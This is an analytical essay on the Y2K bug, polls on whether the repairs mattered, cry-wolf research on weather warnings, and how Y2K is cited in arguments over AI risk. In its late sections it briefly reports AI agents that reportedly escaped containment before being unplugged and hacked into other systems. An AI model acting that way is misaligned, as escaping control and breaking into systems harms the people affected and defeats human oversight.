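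One American state tested more directly whether the repairs were needed. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, an explainer for Slate from early 2000, reports that the state left three of its computers unrepaired and that all three shut down when they reached 1 January. Three machines prove very little about a whole economy, especially if somebody picked them to make a point. But the test was easy to run, and a few hundred like it would have provided better evidence than most of the speeches.

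### What polls found in 2000 and 2024

Most Americans did not share the critics' view in January 2000. On 2 January, CBS News interviewed 707 adults by telephone and asked why there had been so few problems. By about two to one, they credited the repairs. A YouGov survey in January 2024 gave a very different result:

| Poll | Answer that favours the precautions | Sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 28 December 1999 | The warnings were "necessary precautions": 59% | They were "unnecessary overreactions": 38% |
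| CBS News, 2 January 2000 | "Time and effort spent fixing them": 63% | "Problems not serious to begin with": 32% |
| YouGov, January 2024 | "A serious problem which was effectively managed": 14% | "An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources": 68% |

The first two polls were taken only five days apart, one on each side of the rollover. Their questions differ, but they show no sign that the quiet night turned many Americans into sceptics. Americans reasoned in the same way about terrorism, which had worried more of them. No attack took place over the New Year, and in a CBS News poll 59 per cent credited the government's precautions, while 32 per cent thought the threats had not been serious.

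The sceptical view has very probably become more common since 2000, though nobody can say by how much. YouGov's 2024 survey combined two claims in one answer, that the problem was exaggerated and that people wasted resources on it. Someone who thought the faults were real but overhyped could have credited the repairs in 2000 and still chosen "exaggerated" in 2024. YouGov also surveyed different people, the youngest of whom had been about five at the rollover and must have learned most of what they know about Y2K from later accounts.

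None of these polls included "hoax" as an answer, so they cannot show how many people believe Y2K was a deliberate deception. Other answers in the 2024 survey suggest that the number is much smaller than 68 per cent. A quarter of respondents said that people had shown the right amount of concern before 2000, and 57 per cent said too much. More respondents approved than disapproved of how computer companies, banks and the government had handled the problem, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought these institutions had committed a fraud. Commentators are right that the public, at least in America, thinks Y2K was exaggerated, but those who say the public thinks it was a hoax go beyond the evidence.

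### Why the sceptical view lasted

Hardly anyone outside the computer departments saw the repairs. In the TIME article *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke*, Uenuma (2019) mentions a programmer whose company rewarded him for a five-year project with lunch and a pen. Companies also kept quiet on purpose. The former computer director of a grocery chain recalled that its executives did not want to publicise their preparations in case the tills failed anyway and the newspapers mocked them.

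The predictions of disaster, by contrast, had been on television and on the covers of books. They also changed what people counted as a failure. Goodwin pointed out that the loss of American satellite intelligence would have been big news in any other week, but looked trivial to people who had been expecting the apocalypse. In YouGov's survey, 72 per cent remembered most other people being very or somewhat concerned about Y2K, but only 32 per cent remembered being concerned themselves. The two figures can't both be accurate if the sample was typical.

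A thorough official evaluation might have corrected some of this, but no government published one. According to Quiggin, the Australian Senate concluded in a five-page report that the country's 12 billion dollars had been well spent. The American report he mentions was 30 pages long. In Britain, the minister who had run the programme wrote in the foreword to the government's report that the hard work had paid off. Quiggin contrasts this with climate change, on which scientists have produced a large body of research over decades and governments have still done too little.

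Another explanation, from psychology, is that people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five studies with university students. In one case, a doctor operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The students rated the doctor's thinking as better if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. When asked, students said that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

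By itself, this bias should have helped the people who repaired computers, because the outcome was good. But Baron and Hershey also found, in cases about gambling, that students thought more highly of a choice if the rejected option turned out badly. With Y2K, the rejected option was to leave the systems alone. Nobody could see how that would have turned out for a bank. The closest cases people could see were Italy and the small hotels, which seemed to have done fine. Anyone who compared the repairs with these cases would naturally conclude that the money had been wasted.

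Voters give politicians little reason to correct this impression. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. The study covered floods and storms, and private companies paid for most of the Y2K work, so it cannot explain the whole reaction. But it suggests why politicians had little to gain from reopening the subject after January 2000.

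### Y2K as an argument against other warnings

During the debate over Britain's departure from the European Union, the Conservative MP Bernard Jenkin told BBC radio that the worry was unnecessary and would puzzle people in hindsight, "a bit like the millennium bug". Another Conservative MP, Jacob Rees-Mogg, had made similar comments, according to ITPro's *The facts of the Y2K bug*. ITPro objected that the comparison ignored the people who had fixed a very real problem. Y2K is at most a precedent for a deadline that passes quietly after years of preparation.

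Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020 under a negotiated agreement, and most trading rules stayed the same until the end of that year. No single midnight could therefore show whether the warnings were right. A forecast of slower economic growth is also much harder to check than a forecast that a till will stop working.

About ten years after the rollover, Farhad Manjoo, then Slate's technology columnist, told On the Media that the preparedness paradox could also follow a successful response to global warming or to H1N1, the flu virus then spreading around the world. He worried that people could conclude, as they had with Y2K, that they should not listen to experts. In 2017, Martyn Thomas complained that people were already arguing this way.

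In 2009 Quiggin reversed the comparison, arguing that the evidence for the Y2K threat had been thin and the evidence for climate change was overwhelming, so a consistent sceptic should have doubted the first and accepted the second. He had noticed that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K effort at the time, and he asked his readers for anything published before 2000 that was sceptical about both. One reader claimed to have written such a piece on an internet forum but could no longer produce it.

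### The anniversaries

Engineers and officials used the twentieth anniversary to defend the work. Peter de Jager told Uenuma that there had been a problem and people had mostly fixed it. Koskinen recalled his flight on New Year's Eve and said, "If nobody had done anything, I wouldn't have taken the flight." The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* warned that people risked drawing "exactly the wrong lessons" from the episode. To work out what had happened to the bug, the Archives of IT in Britain went back to its more than 150 interviews with people who had helped develop the country's computing.

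These accounts are valuable because they describe work that the public never saw, but they come largely from people who did the work or admired it, and they add few new measurements. *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*, an essay in the Star Tribune, says that the $100 billion spent in America "dwarfs the estimated cost of doing nothing". The author must have meant that doing nothing would have cost far more, but no official body had produced a reliable estimate of that cost. The essay is more persuasive when it argues that Y2K made everyone notice how much they depended on complicated computer systems. The historian Zachary Loeb is also interested in that dependence.

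The documentary *Time Bomb Y2K* (2023), directed by Brian Becker and Marley McDonald, uses only footage from the period and shows the programmers and officials at work as well as the survivalists. HBO first broadcast it on 30 December 2023, less than two weeks before YouGov began the survey in which only 14 per cent said that people had managed a serious problem effectively.

Quiggin wrote on the 25th anniversary that "no one much has changed their mind". He thought people's opinions depended on their own experience of the problem. Programmers in large organisations had found and fixed plenty of faults. When an instant expert told a small business owner to pay up or risk collapse, the owner had good reason to call it a hoax. Quiggin explained his own view the same way. He had been on the board of a government organisation that mainly produced reports and had no systems that depended critically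 on the date, yet the official advice included checking its microwave ovens.

In the comments under Quiggin's article, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems in Queensland wrote that his team had found faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients. Quiggin told him and another commenter who defended the repairs that they were confirming his point. Quiggin is probably right about the people who took part in the argument in 1999. The general public was different, since most Americans still thought in January 2000 that the repairs had worked.

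## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

By 2024, most Americans thought people had exaggerated the danger of Y2K. This belief puts later warners in a credibility trap only if it also makes people respond less to warnings about other things. Researchers call this weaker response the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it mostly with weather warnings, which are frequent and soon turn out right or wrong. They usually measure how common false alarms are by the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event follows. For American tornado warnings, it is about 75 per cent.

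### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the effect well known with his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. Signs such as heart rate indicated that they were less afraid the second time. This suggests that even one false alarm can weaken an emotional reaction, but people can feel calm and still take shelter.

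LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested decisions instead. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a night when it froze cost $5,000. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent, because 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000.

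A computer program advised most of the students when to salt. LeClerc changed how cautious it was, so that some groups saw many more false alarms than others. All groups had the same 18 freezing nights. The results for the 323 students who received advice were:

| Program advised salting if the chance of frost was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
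|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the same decisions as a control group who got no advice. Students whose program gave the most false alarms trusted it least and followed it less than the two middle groups did. These differences are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a moderate effect. But the program with the fewest false alarms had no influence, probably because it failed to warn of 11 of the 18 frosts.

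The two middle groups, which were only four percentage points apart, did not differ significantly. Telling students the probability of frost worked better. Among those whose program used the 20 per cent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. A student who knows that the chance of frost is 25 per cent expects no frost on three nights out of four, and so has less reason to blame the program when none comes.

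The students averaged about 19 years old and could win only a few dollars, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave when their lives are at risk. Its big advantage over studies of real storms is that the groups differed only in the advice they received.

### Two hurricanes in South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had a team interview 271 people outside large shops in two South Carolina resorts. Dow (1998) reported in *Crying Wolf* that 42 per cent had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, so more people left for the second hurricane, after the first had been a false alarm.

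Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden some loss of trust. But 76 per cent of people made the same decision both times. If all three percentages describe the same people, about 21 per cent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, while only about 3 per cent left for Bertha and stayed for Fran. The false alarm can't have discouraged many of those who evacuated the first time from leaving again.

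The interviewers also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21 per cent said no, and 48 per cent said it depended, usually on the storm's strength and path. Only a few of those who said no mentioned earlier false alarms, and 81 per cent of them had stayed at home for both storms anyway. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* is consistent with this. In its survey about an imaginary hurricane, the best predictors of a plan to leave were the belief that leaving would work and the fear of getting hurt at home.

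Asked for their most reliable source of information, 15 to 18 per cent of people named the Weather Channel and only 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office. Dow saw this as a loss of official credibility, but she had no figures from before 1996, so the false alarms may not have caused it. People who watched the storm's track on television could also see why it had missed them.

### Tornado deaths and tornado surveys

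The strongest evidence for a harmful effect comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other known factors held constant, a local false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe how people responded to the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways their statistics did not account for, such as how easily people can reach a shelter.

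For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 households between 2008 and 2010 after 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. They finished the calls for each event within about a month. They then compared what people said they had done with the county's false-alarm ratio over three years. For every ten-point increase in that ratio, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower.

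A false-alarm ratio ten points higher was associated with a drop of about 39 per cent in the odds of sheltering. If half of the households in a county take shelter, only about 38 per cent would do so with the higher ratio. Lacking a family emergency plan was associated with the same fall in the odds of taking action as a false-alarm ratio almost 40 points higher.

However, most people underestimated how often their warnings were false. Almost 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most of these counties more than half of the warnings had been false. Neither a household's rating nor its trust in local weather forecasters predicted how it responded. The finding about trust does not fit the theory that false alarms make people ignore later warnings by destroying trust.

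People may react to experience that they cannot quantify. But the study's result could also be misleading. Only 11 per cent of the sampled telephone numbers led to an interview, and people over 65 were heavily overrepresented. More importantly, the study compared only 17 places, so any other difference between the counties with high ratios and the rest could look like an effect of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution.

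Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find the same pattern in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. They surveyed about 4,100 adults in 12 south-eastern states in 2016, using four online surveys. On average, respondents thought 39 per cent of their tornado warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The perceived and true figures were not correlated, and the true figure did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising by about 8 per cent for every ten-point increase in the percentage of warnings they thought were false.

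The margins of error that Lim and colleagues report are too narrow to explain the difference between the two results. They allow a fall of at most about 6 per cent in the odds per ten points, while Trainor and colleagues found a fall of 18 per cent.

After a false tornado alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than they felt during a warning. Fifty-eight per cent said false alarms made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, although 44 per cent said they became more critical. These answers describe how people think they behave, and few would want to tell a researcher that they ignore tornado warnings.

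### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from studies that measure different things:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dow | Evacuation before and after one false alarm | More people left for the second, stronger storm |
| Simmons and Sutter | Casualties in areas with different false-alarm ratios | 12 to 29% more deaths per standard deviation |
| Trainor and colleagues | Reported action and the true county ratio | Odds of acting 18% lower per ten points |
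| Lim and colleagues | Reported action and the true county ratio | No significant effect |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Decisions by groups given different false-alarm rates | Worse at both extremes |

One likely explanation is that Dow's respondents had just been through one false alarm, while LeClerc's students had up to 38. People learn little about the next storm from one mistaken evacuation, but they learn something real about the source from dozens of false alarms. Responding less may then even be sensible, because people should sometimes ignore a warning that is right only once in a hundred times and expensive to act on.

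The difference between the true false-alarm ratio and the one people perceive also matters, but it does not explain the disagreement, because both tornado surveys used each county's true ratio and got different answers. The range of counties may be part of the reason. In the south-east, about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false. When false alarms are this common across a region, a few more may make little difference. Lim and colleagues also asked about tornadoes at any time in the past, so some people were probably relying on dim memories.

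Explaining a false alarm afterwards might also affect how people respond to later warnings, but none of these studies tested this. The National Weather Service had no routine way of telling people that a tornado warning had been false, or why. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm in their own words, 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, 35 per cent described a warning with no good basis, and a few said that forecasters had lied to them. These definitions did not predict whether people took shelter. LeClerc's study came closest to testing the effect of giving reasons. Showing students probabilities helped, but they saw them before the outcome.

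The fear of crying wolf can itself do harm. Mackie (2016), in *‘Deaf Ears'*, describes officials who may play down a danger or delay a warning because they worry that the public will get tired of hearing it. By the mid-2010s, American forecasters were issuing fewer false tornado warnings, but they were also missing more tornadoes and giving shorter notice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, their skill had not changed, but they had raised the threshold for issuing a warning. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but his own 2009 results suggest that less warning would lead to about as many deaths as fewer false alarms would prevent.

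### Near misses and the two stories about Y2K

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not because of luck. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley often find that people learn the wrong lesson from near misses.

Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen describe one of their experiments in the *Harvard Business Review* article "How to Avoid Catastrophe" (2011). Participants controlled an imaginary vehicle on Mars and had to decide whether to drive or wait. A severe sandstorm was almost certain, and driving through it carried a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew that the vehicle had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those without this information.

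Anyone who believed the 40 per cent figure should have ignored the earlier storms. Participants may have doubted it, with some reason, because a vehicle facing that risk each time would survive three storms in a row only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). But a few lucky trips hardly justify a rise from 13 to 75 per cent.

People can become more or less cautious after a near miss, depending on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin showed this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), using imaginary cases about hurricanes at home, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who thought of the event as a disaster that did not happen concluded that they were safe and took more risk the next time, while those led by the description to think of a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

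Something similar may happen with Y2K. A manager who believes the sceptics' version, in which computers were sturdy all along and little would have gone wrong, will probably worry less about the next fault in old software. The engineers' version includes an anti-aircraft missile that would not have worked and tests that shut down a Swedish reactor. This is much closer to a disaster that almost happened, and it should make the same manager more careful.

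The engineers' version is also a success story, and "We did our job", as Peter de Jager put it, could leave people thinking that programmers will always finish in time and nobody else has to do anything. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that defenders of the repairs would do better to describe particular systems that failed in testing than to praise the effort. But Y2K was not strictly a near miss. If the engineers are right, the world escaped through work rather than luck, and the experiments did not test that kind of story.

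### The year 2038 problem

If Y2K made people ignore later warnings, the effect would most likely show in their response to the next big date fault. Many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the count in 32 bits, one of which is used for the sign. The largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647, which the count will reach at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later it will turn negative, and an unrepaired program will read the date as December 1901. As with Y2K, programs that handle future dates can fail years earlier.

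No published study appears to measure whether the memory of Y2K has made people less willing to deal with the 2038 bug or act on any other technical warning. The evidence is anecdotal. De Jager said that some people still believed he had been part of a hoax and that the belief hurt his business. Politicians have used the millennium bug to dismiss other warnings, but they might have dismissed them anyway, and nobody has shown that the comparison changed their audiences' minds.

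However, Y2K may have taught programmers to take dates seriously, even while the public came to think of it as a joke. In 2020, 18 years before the deadline, the developers of Linux, which runs most servers and a great deal of embedded equipment, released a version that lets 32-bit machines run past 2038. Splunk also sent its customers a correction before its two-digit years ran out in 2020. But these repairs were made by software makers, who always knew most about the problem, so they don't show whether a factory owner will pay to replace an old controller.

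A direct test would be cheap. Researchers could give one group of IT managers the sceptics' account of Y2K, a second group the engineers' account, and a third group no account, then ask each manager how much of next year's budget should go to looking for 2038 faults. This would measure stated intentions rather than actual spending, but it would be better evidence than any available now.

### From storms to new technology

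The weather studies can't show how people respond when a warning may have prevented the harm it described, because none of them includes such a case. Taking shelter has no effect on a tornado, so everyone can see afterwards whether the warning was false. But if nothing goes wrong after people repair computers or restrict an AI model, the warning may have been false or their actions may have prevented the harm.

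The studies also deal with one source that keeps warning about the same hazard. The counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Y2K happened once, and the people who now warn about AI are mostly not the people who warned about Y2K. For the credibility trap to apply to AI, distrust would have to spread from one group of experts to another and last for decades. That might happen, but the researchers didn't test for it.

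Another difference is that a tornado false alarm usually takes up less than an hour of a household's time, whereas the United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K. People may resent an expensive false alarm more than one that takes little of their time. The decision to act on a warning like Y2K also belongs to managers and officials with budgets and lawyers, whose reasons have little in common with those of a family hearing a siren.

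People have few comparable events to learn from, so they probably rely more on the stories they hear about them. This makes the near-miss experiments more relevant to AI than the tornado surveys, even though the experiments used imaginary situations. LeClerc's finding about probabilities may also apply to AI. In July 1998, Ross Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption from Y2K at about 5 per cent, and the quiet New Year did not discredit him. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance that an AI system will cause a disaster within a year likewise expects 19 quiet years out of 20, and people are more likely to believe this if the forecaster says it at the start.

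## How Y2K is used in the argument over AI risk

Writers were comparing AI with Y2K in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, but they disagreed about what the comparison showed. *AI* (2023), an article in the British magazine The Critic, asks whether people fear extinction by AI only because humanity needs to "frighten itself witless". It gives Y2K as an earlier example, on the grounds that countries fared about equally well whatever they spent. But Italy and Russia, which seemed to have done nothing, had done a good deal of repair work.

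That November, the American columnist Peggy Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, passed on an acquaintance's theory that the century so far had been a "reverse Y2K", in which computers did their damage after 2000, through addictive and divisive social media, and few people watched for it because the rollover had gone well. Noonan thought people were accepting AI just as passively. She concluded, "We have to focus as if this is Y2K, only real." The phrase "only real" implies that the bug was imaginary, but elsewhere in the column she wrote that remedies may have saved the day.

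### AI alarm as another panic

In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, published in February 2026, the statistician William Briggs dismissed fears about AI by comparing them to Y2K. He had told people online that AI was just computer models that anyone could unplug, and they replied that everything would crash without it. "It's like Y2K was infected by covid," he wrote. He argued that air traffic control, airlines and the SWIFT payment network had all gone down at times and life had continued.

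This is a fair point about short failures, and it fits what happened in January 2000. But unplugging a system works only if somebody notices the problem in time. According to a Wired report quoted in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), swarms of AI agents escaped from containment before anyone unplugged them and hacked into other systems.

The comparison became common again in the autumn. On 16 September, David Strom (2026) suggested in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* that somebody had planned the panic in advance, though he admitted there was "no direct proof". The same day, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, he accepted that cyberattacks and economic damage were real dangers. In November, Kenneth Smith (2026) published *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, with a subtitle that called for the nation to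 modernise "but safely". So people who call AI the new Y2K may still support precautions.

### Y2K as a warning that people heeded and then mocked

Defenders of AI warnings use the same history to predict how the public will treat those warnings. In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, the blogger Bryan (2026) pointed to the preparedness paradox: once people had fixed the bug, everyone decided the experts had been wrong. He thought the same would happen to people working on AI safety.

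The history doesn't fully fit this argument, because in January 2000 most Americans still credited the repairs with preventing serious failures. People can also use the argument to defend any warning, unless there is separate evidence of the danger. For Y2K, that evidence came from tests with clocks set forward. Someone making the same claim about AI needs comparable evidence, such as a dangerous ability that testers found in a model before its makers restricted it.

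### Dependence on systems that nobody sees

Loeb, writing in May 2026, focuses more on people's dependence on computers they never saw than on whether Y2K nearly ended the world. PDD-63, a presidential directive of May 1998, stated that the systems behind America's infrastructure had become "increasingly automated and interlinked" and that this created new vulnerabilities. A government commission had already used Y2K as an example.

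Loeb asks the same questions about AI. He wants to know which harmless-looking technical standards adopted today to save money will cause trouble in thirty years, and how far someone who refuses to use AI still depends on it because their bank, telephone company or energy supplier uses it. He quotes Robert Bemer, who warned early about Y2K and wrote in 1974 that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational."

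This is the safest of the lessons people draw from Y2K. It holds whether the repairs were essential or excessive, so even Quiggin could accept it. It is also a reply to Briggs, since the more hospitals and banks rely on an AI system, the harder it is to switch off. But Loeb probably goes too far when he recommends looking at dependence "instead of" catastrophe, because dependence could make a catastrophe hard to stop.

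Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) makes a similar argument more aggressively. Its example is a con artist who claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers. He had planted the claim all over the internet, so when people looked him up, the search engine's AI confirmed it. Errors like this matter more as institutions rely on AI for decisions. But the agents that hacked other systems that summer were dangerous because they were good at hacking, so unreliability can't be the whole problem.

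### The record of failed predictions

People who dismiss AI risk usually cite Y2K as one item in a list of past panics. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, from July 2026, lists nine panics, from writing and the printing press to video games and the internet, as a reason to bet that fears about AI will pass too. None of the nine, as listed there, was a fear that the technology would kill everyone. Some of the fears also came partly true. Socrates worried that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now learn long poems by heart. The blogger algon33 argued in *The doomers were right*, from October 2025, that the pessimists of the past got many details wrong, but that much of what they expected to lose did disappear.

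Some lists of false warnings include disasters that happened but were smaller than predicted. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis, includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. Covid-19 killed 7 million people over three years, by Lewis's own figure, even with lockdowns and vaccines. Other lists mix up different kinds of prediction. Writing in Fortune (2026), Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school recalled forecasts that robots would take factory jobs, but employment has grown as new robots have been introduced. That is a reason to doubt forecasts about jobs, but it has little bearing on warnings about cyberattacks or loss of control of AI.

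Ben Landau-Taylor has a better argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), because he looks only at predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. He describes eight since the First World War: ever more destructive weapons in general, the blast of nuclear bombs, worldwide fallout from "cobalt bombs", nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He argues that each time, serious thinkers showed that a disaster was possible in principle, and then they or their popularisers jumped to the claim that it was coming soon. In his account, the public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest. Landau-Taylor accepts that this pattern doesn't show whether any particular prediction is right, and that people should judge each one on its technical merits.

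His own list shows why. The three nuclear predictions were about what would happen in a nuclear war, and there has not been one. He has other objections to them, such as that smoke from real fires did not behave as nuclear winter models assumed. Pollution became less dangerous partly because most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, so counting it as a false alarm is the same mistake as calling Y2K a hoax because the repairs worked. It is too early to judge the prediction about global warming. That leaves three fairly clear failures. The Second World War did not end civilisation, there was no worldwide famine in the 1970s, and industry has not run out of metals.

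Laplace's rule of succession is a crude way to turn a record like this into a probability. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next prediction a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of coming true, which is 10 per cent after eight failures and 20 per cent after three. The rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, which favours the pessimists, so neither number is a forecast. But a handful of failures is clearly too short a record to show that the danger is negligible. The record could also hardly include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

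The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, complains that the new alarmists have learned to protect themselves from being proved wrong. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a well-known scholar of international relations, declared that nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it, and his prediction looked worse with each year that passed without one. Someone who now gives AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say, if humanity survives, that they were "90 percent right". A senior Anthropic employee had just given a figure of more than 10 per cent.

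Mueller is correct that waiting won't test such a forecast. Suppose a reader is undecided between a forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the reader's belief in the first forecaster falls from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47 per cent. An honest forecast can be this hard to check, because some dangers do have a probability of about 10 per cent. Readers can learn more from whether the same forecasters are right about nearer events, such as what the next models will be able to do.

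Scott Alexander tried to understand the whole style of argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Somebody had argued online that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI would be safe too. Alexander replied that it is just as easy to list dangers people should have worried about more, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin. To use past panics as a guide, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had done this or could. An example also means very little if the person who offers it went looking for examples on one side. (He adds that the fear of coffee wasn't even silly. Kings thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and they did help to.)

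He then admits that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known, but it shows nothing about AI. The same objection applies to Y2K, whichever side uses it, because it is a single case and the people who bring it up have usually made up their minds already.

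### GPT-2, the pause letter and other alleged false alarms

A more specific accusation is that people who warn about AI have already cried wolf. The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

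GPT-2 did no great harm, so the delay was probably unnecessary. But OpenAI had warned about misleading text, not the end of the world, and stronger models later did bring cheap machine-written spam. The delay lasted nine months, and releasing a model in stages has since become an ordinary way to handle one that might be dangerous.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (The Conversation, *No, AI probably won't kill us all*). More than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. The six months passed without a disaster. In May 2023 more than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed a second statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with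 pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Morozov, 2023, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*).

Neither text included a date for a catastrophe, so neither has failed as a prediction. The six months passed without a disaster, which counts against anyone who expected the next model after GPT-4 to be disastrous, but the letter was a request for time to prepare and contained no such forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that machines might become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his estimate can't be proved wrong before 2043.

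People who warned about AI did make mistakes. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier still thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, partly because one flaw can affect every copy of a system, as it did with the date bug. But he concluded that he should learn "not to sign on to group statements". Some proposals for regulation also set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta's Llama 2 had already used about 8 × 10²³, by a standard estimate (6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion words or parts of words), and anyone could download it. When a model covered by such a proposal turns out to be harmless, people remember the proposal as a prediction, even though it wasn't one.

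The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks AI carries many real risks, has a different concern. He writes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that stirring up fear might harm the cause of safety. He called the scenario, in which AI may destroy humanity within a few years, a work of fiction. In 2026 he went further, suggesting in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that constant talk of world-changing AI made the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, more determined to have it for military use without Anthropic's restrictions. On this view, officials believed what the warners said about AI's power but ignored what they said about its danger.

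Events since 2023 do not look much like a false-alarm effect. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties. Six months later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 25 million views. Views are a poor measure of belief, but people had clearly not stopped listening. In December, a sceptical columnist in TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* decided not to ignore the warnings about encryption, although he still saw no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on earth.

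### Do AI companies gain by warning?

Unlike Y2K consultants, who sold repairs, AI companies sell the technology they warn about. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, thinks the warnings are good for business. Whenever AI drops out of the news, he writes, somebody from the industry says it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, suspects another motive. He argued in RealClearWorld in February 2026 that if people believe only AI developers can understand the danger, the developers will end up regulating themselves.

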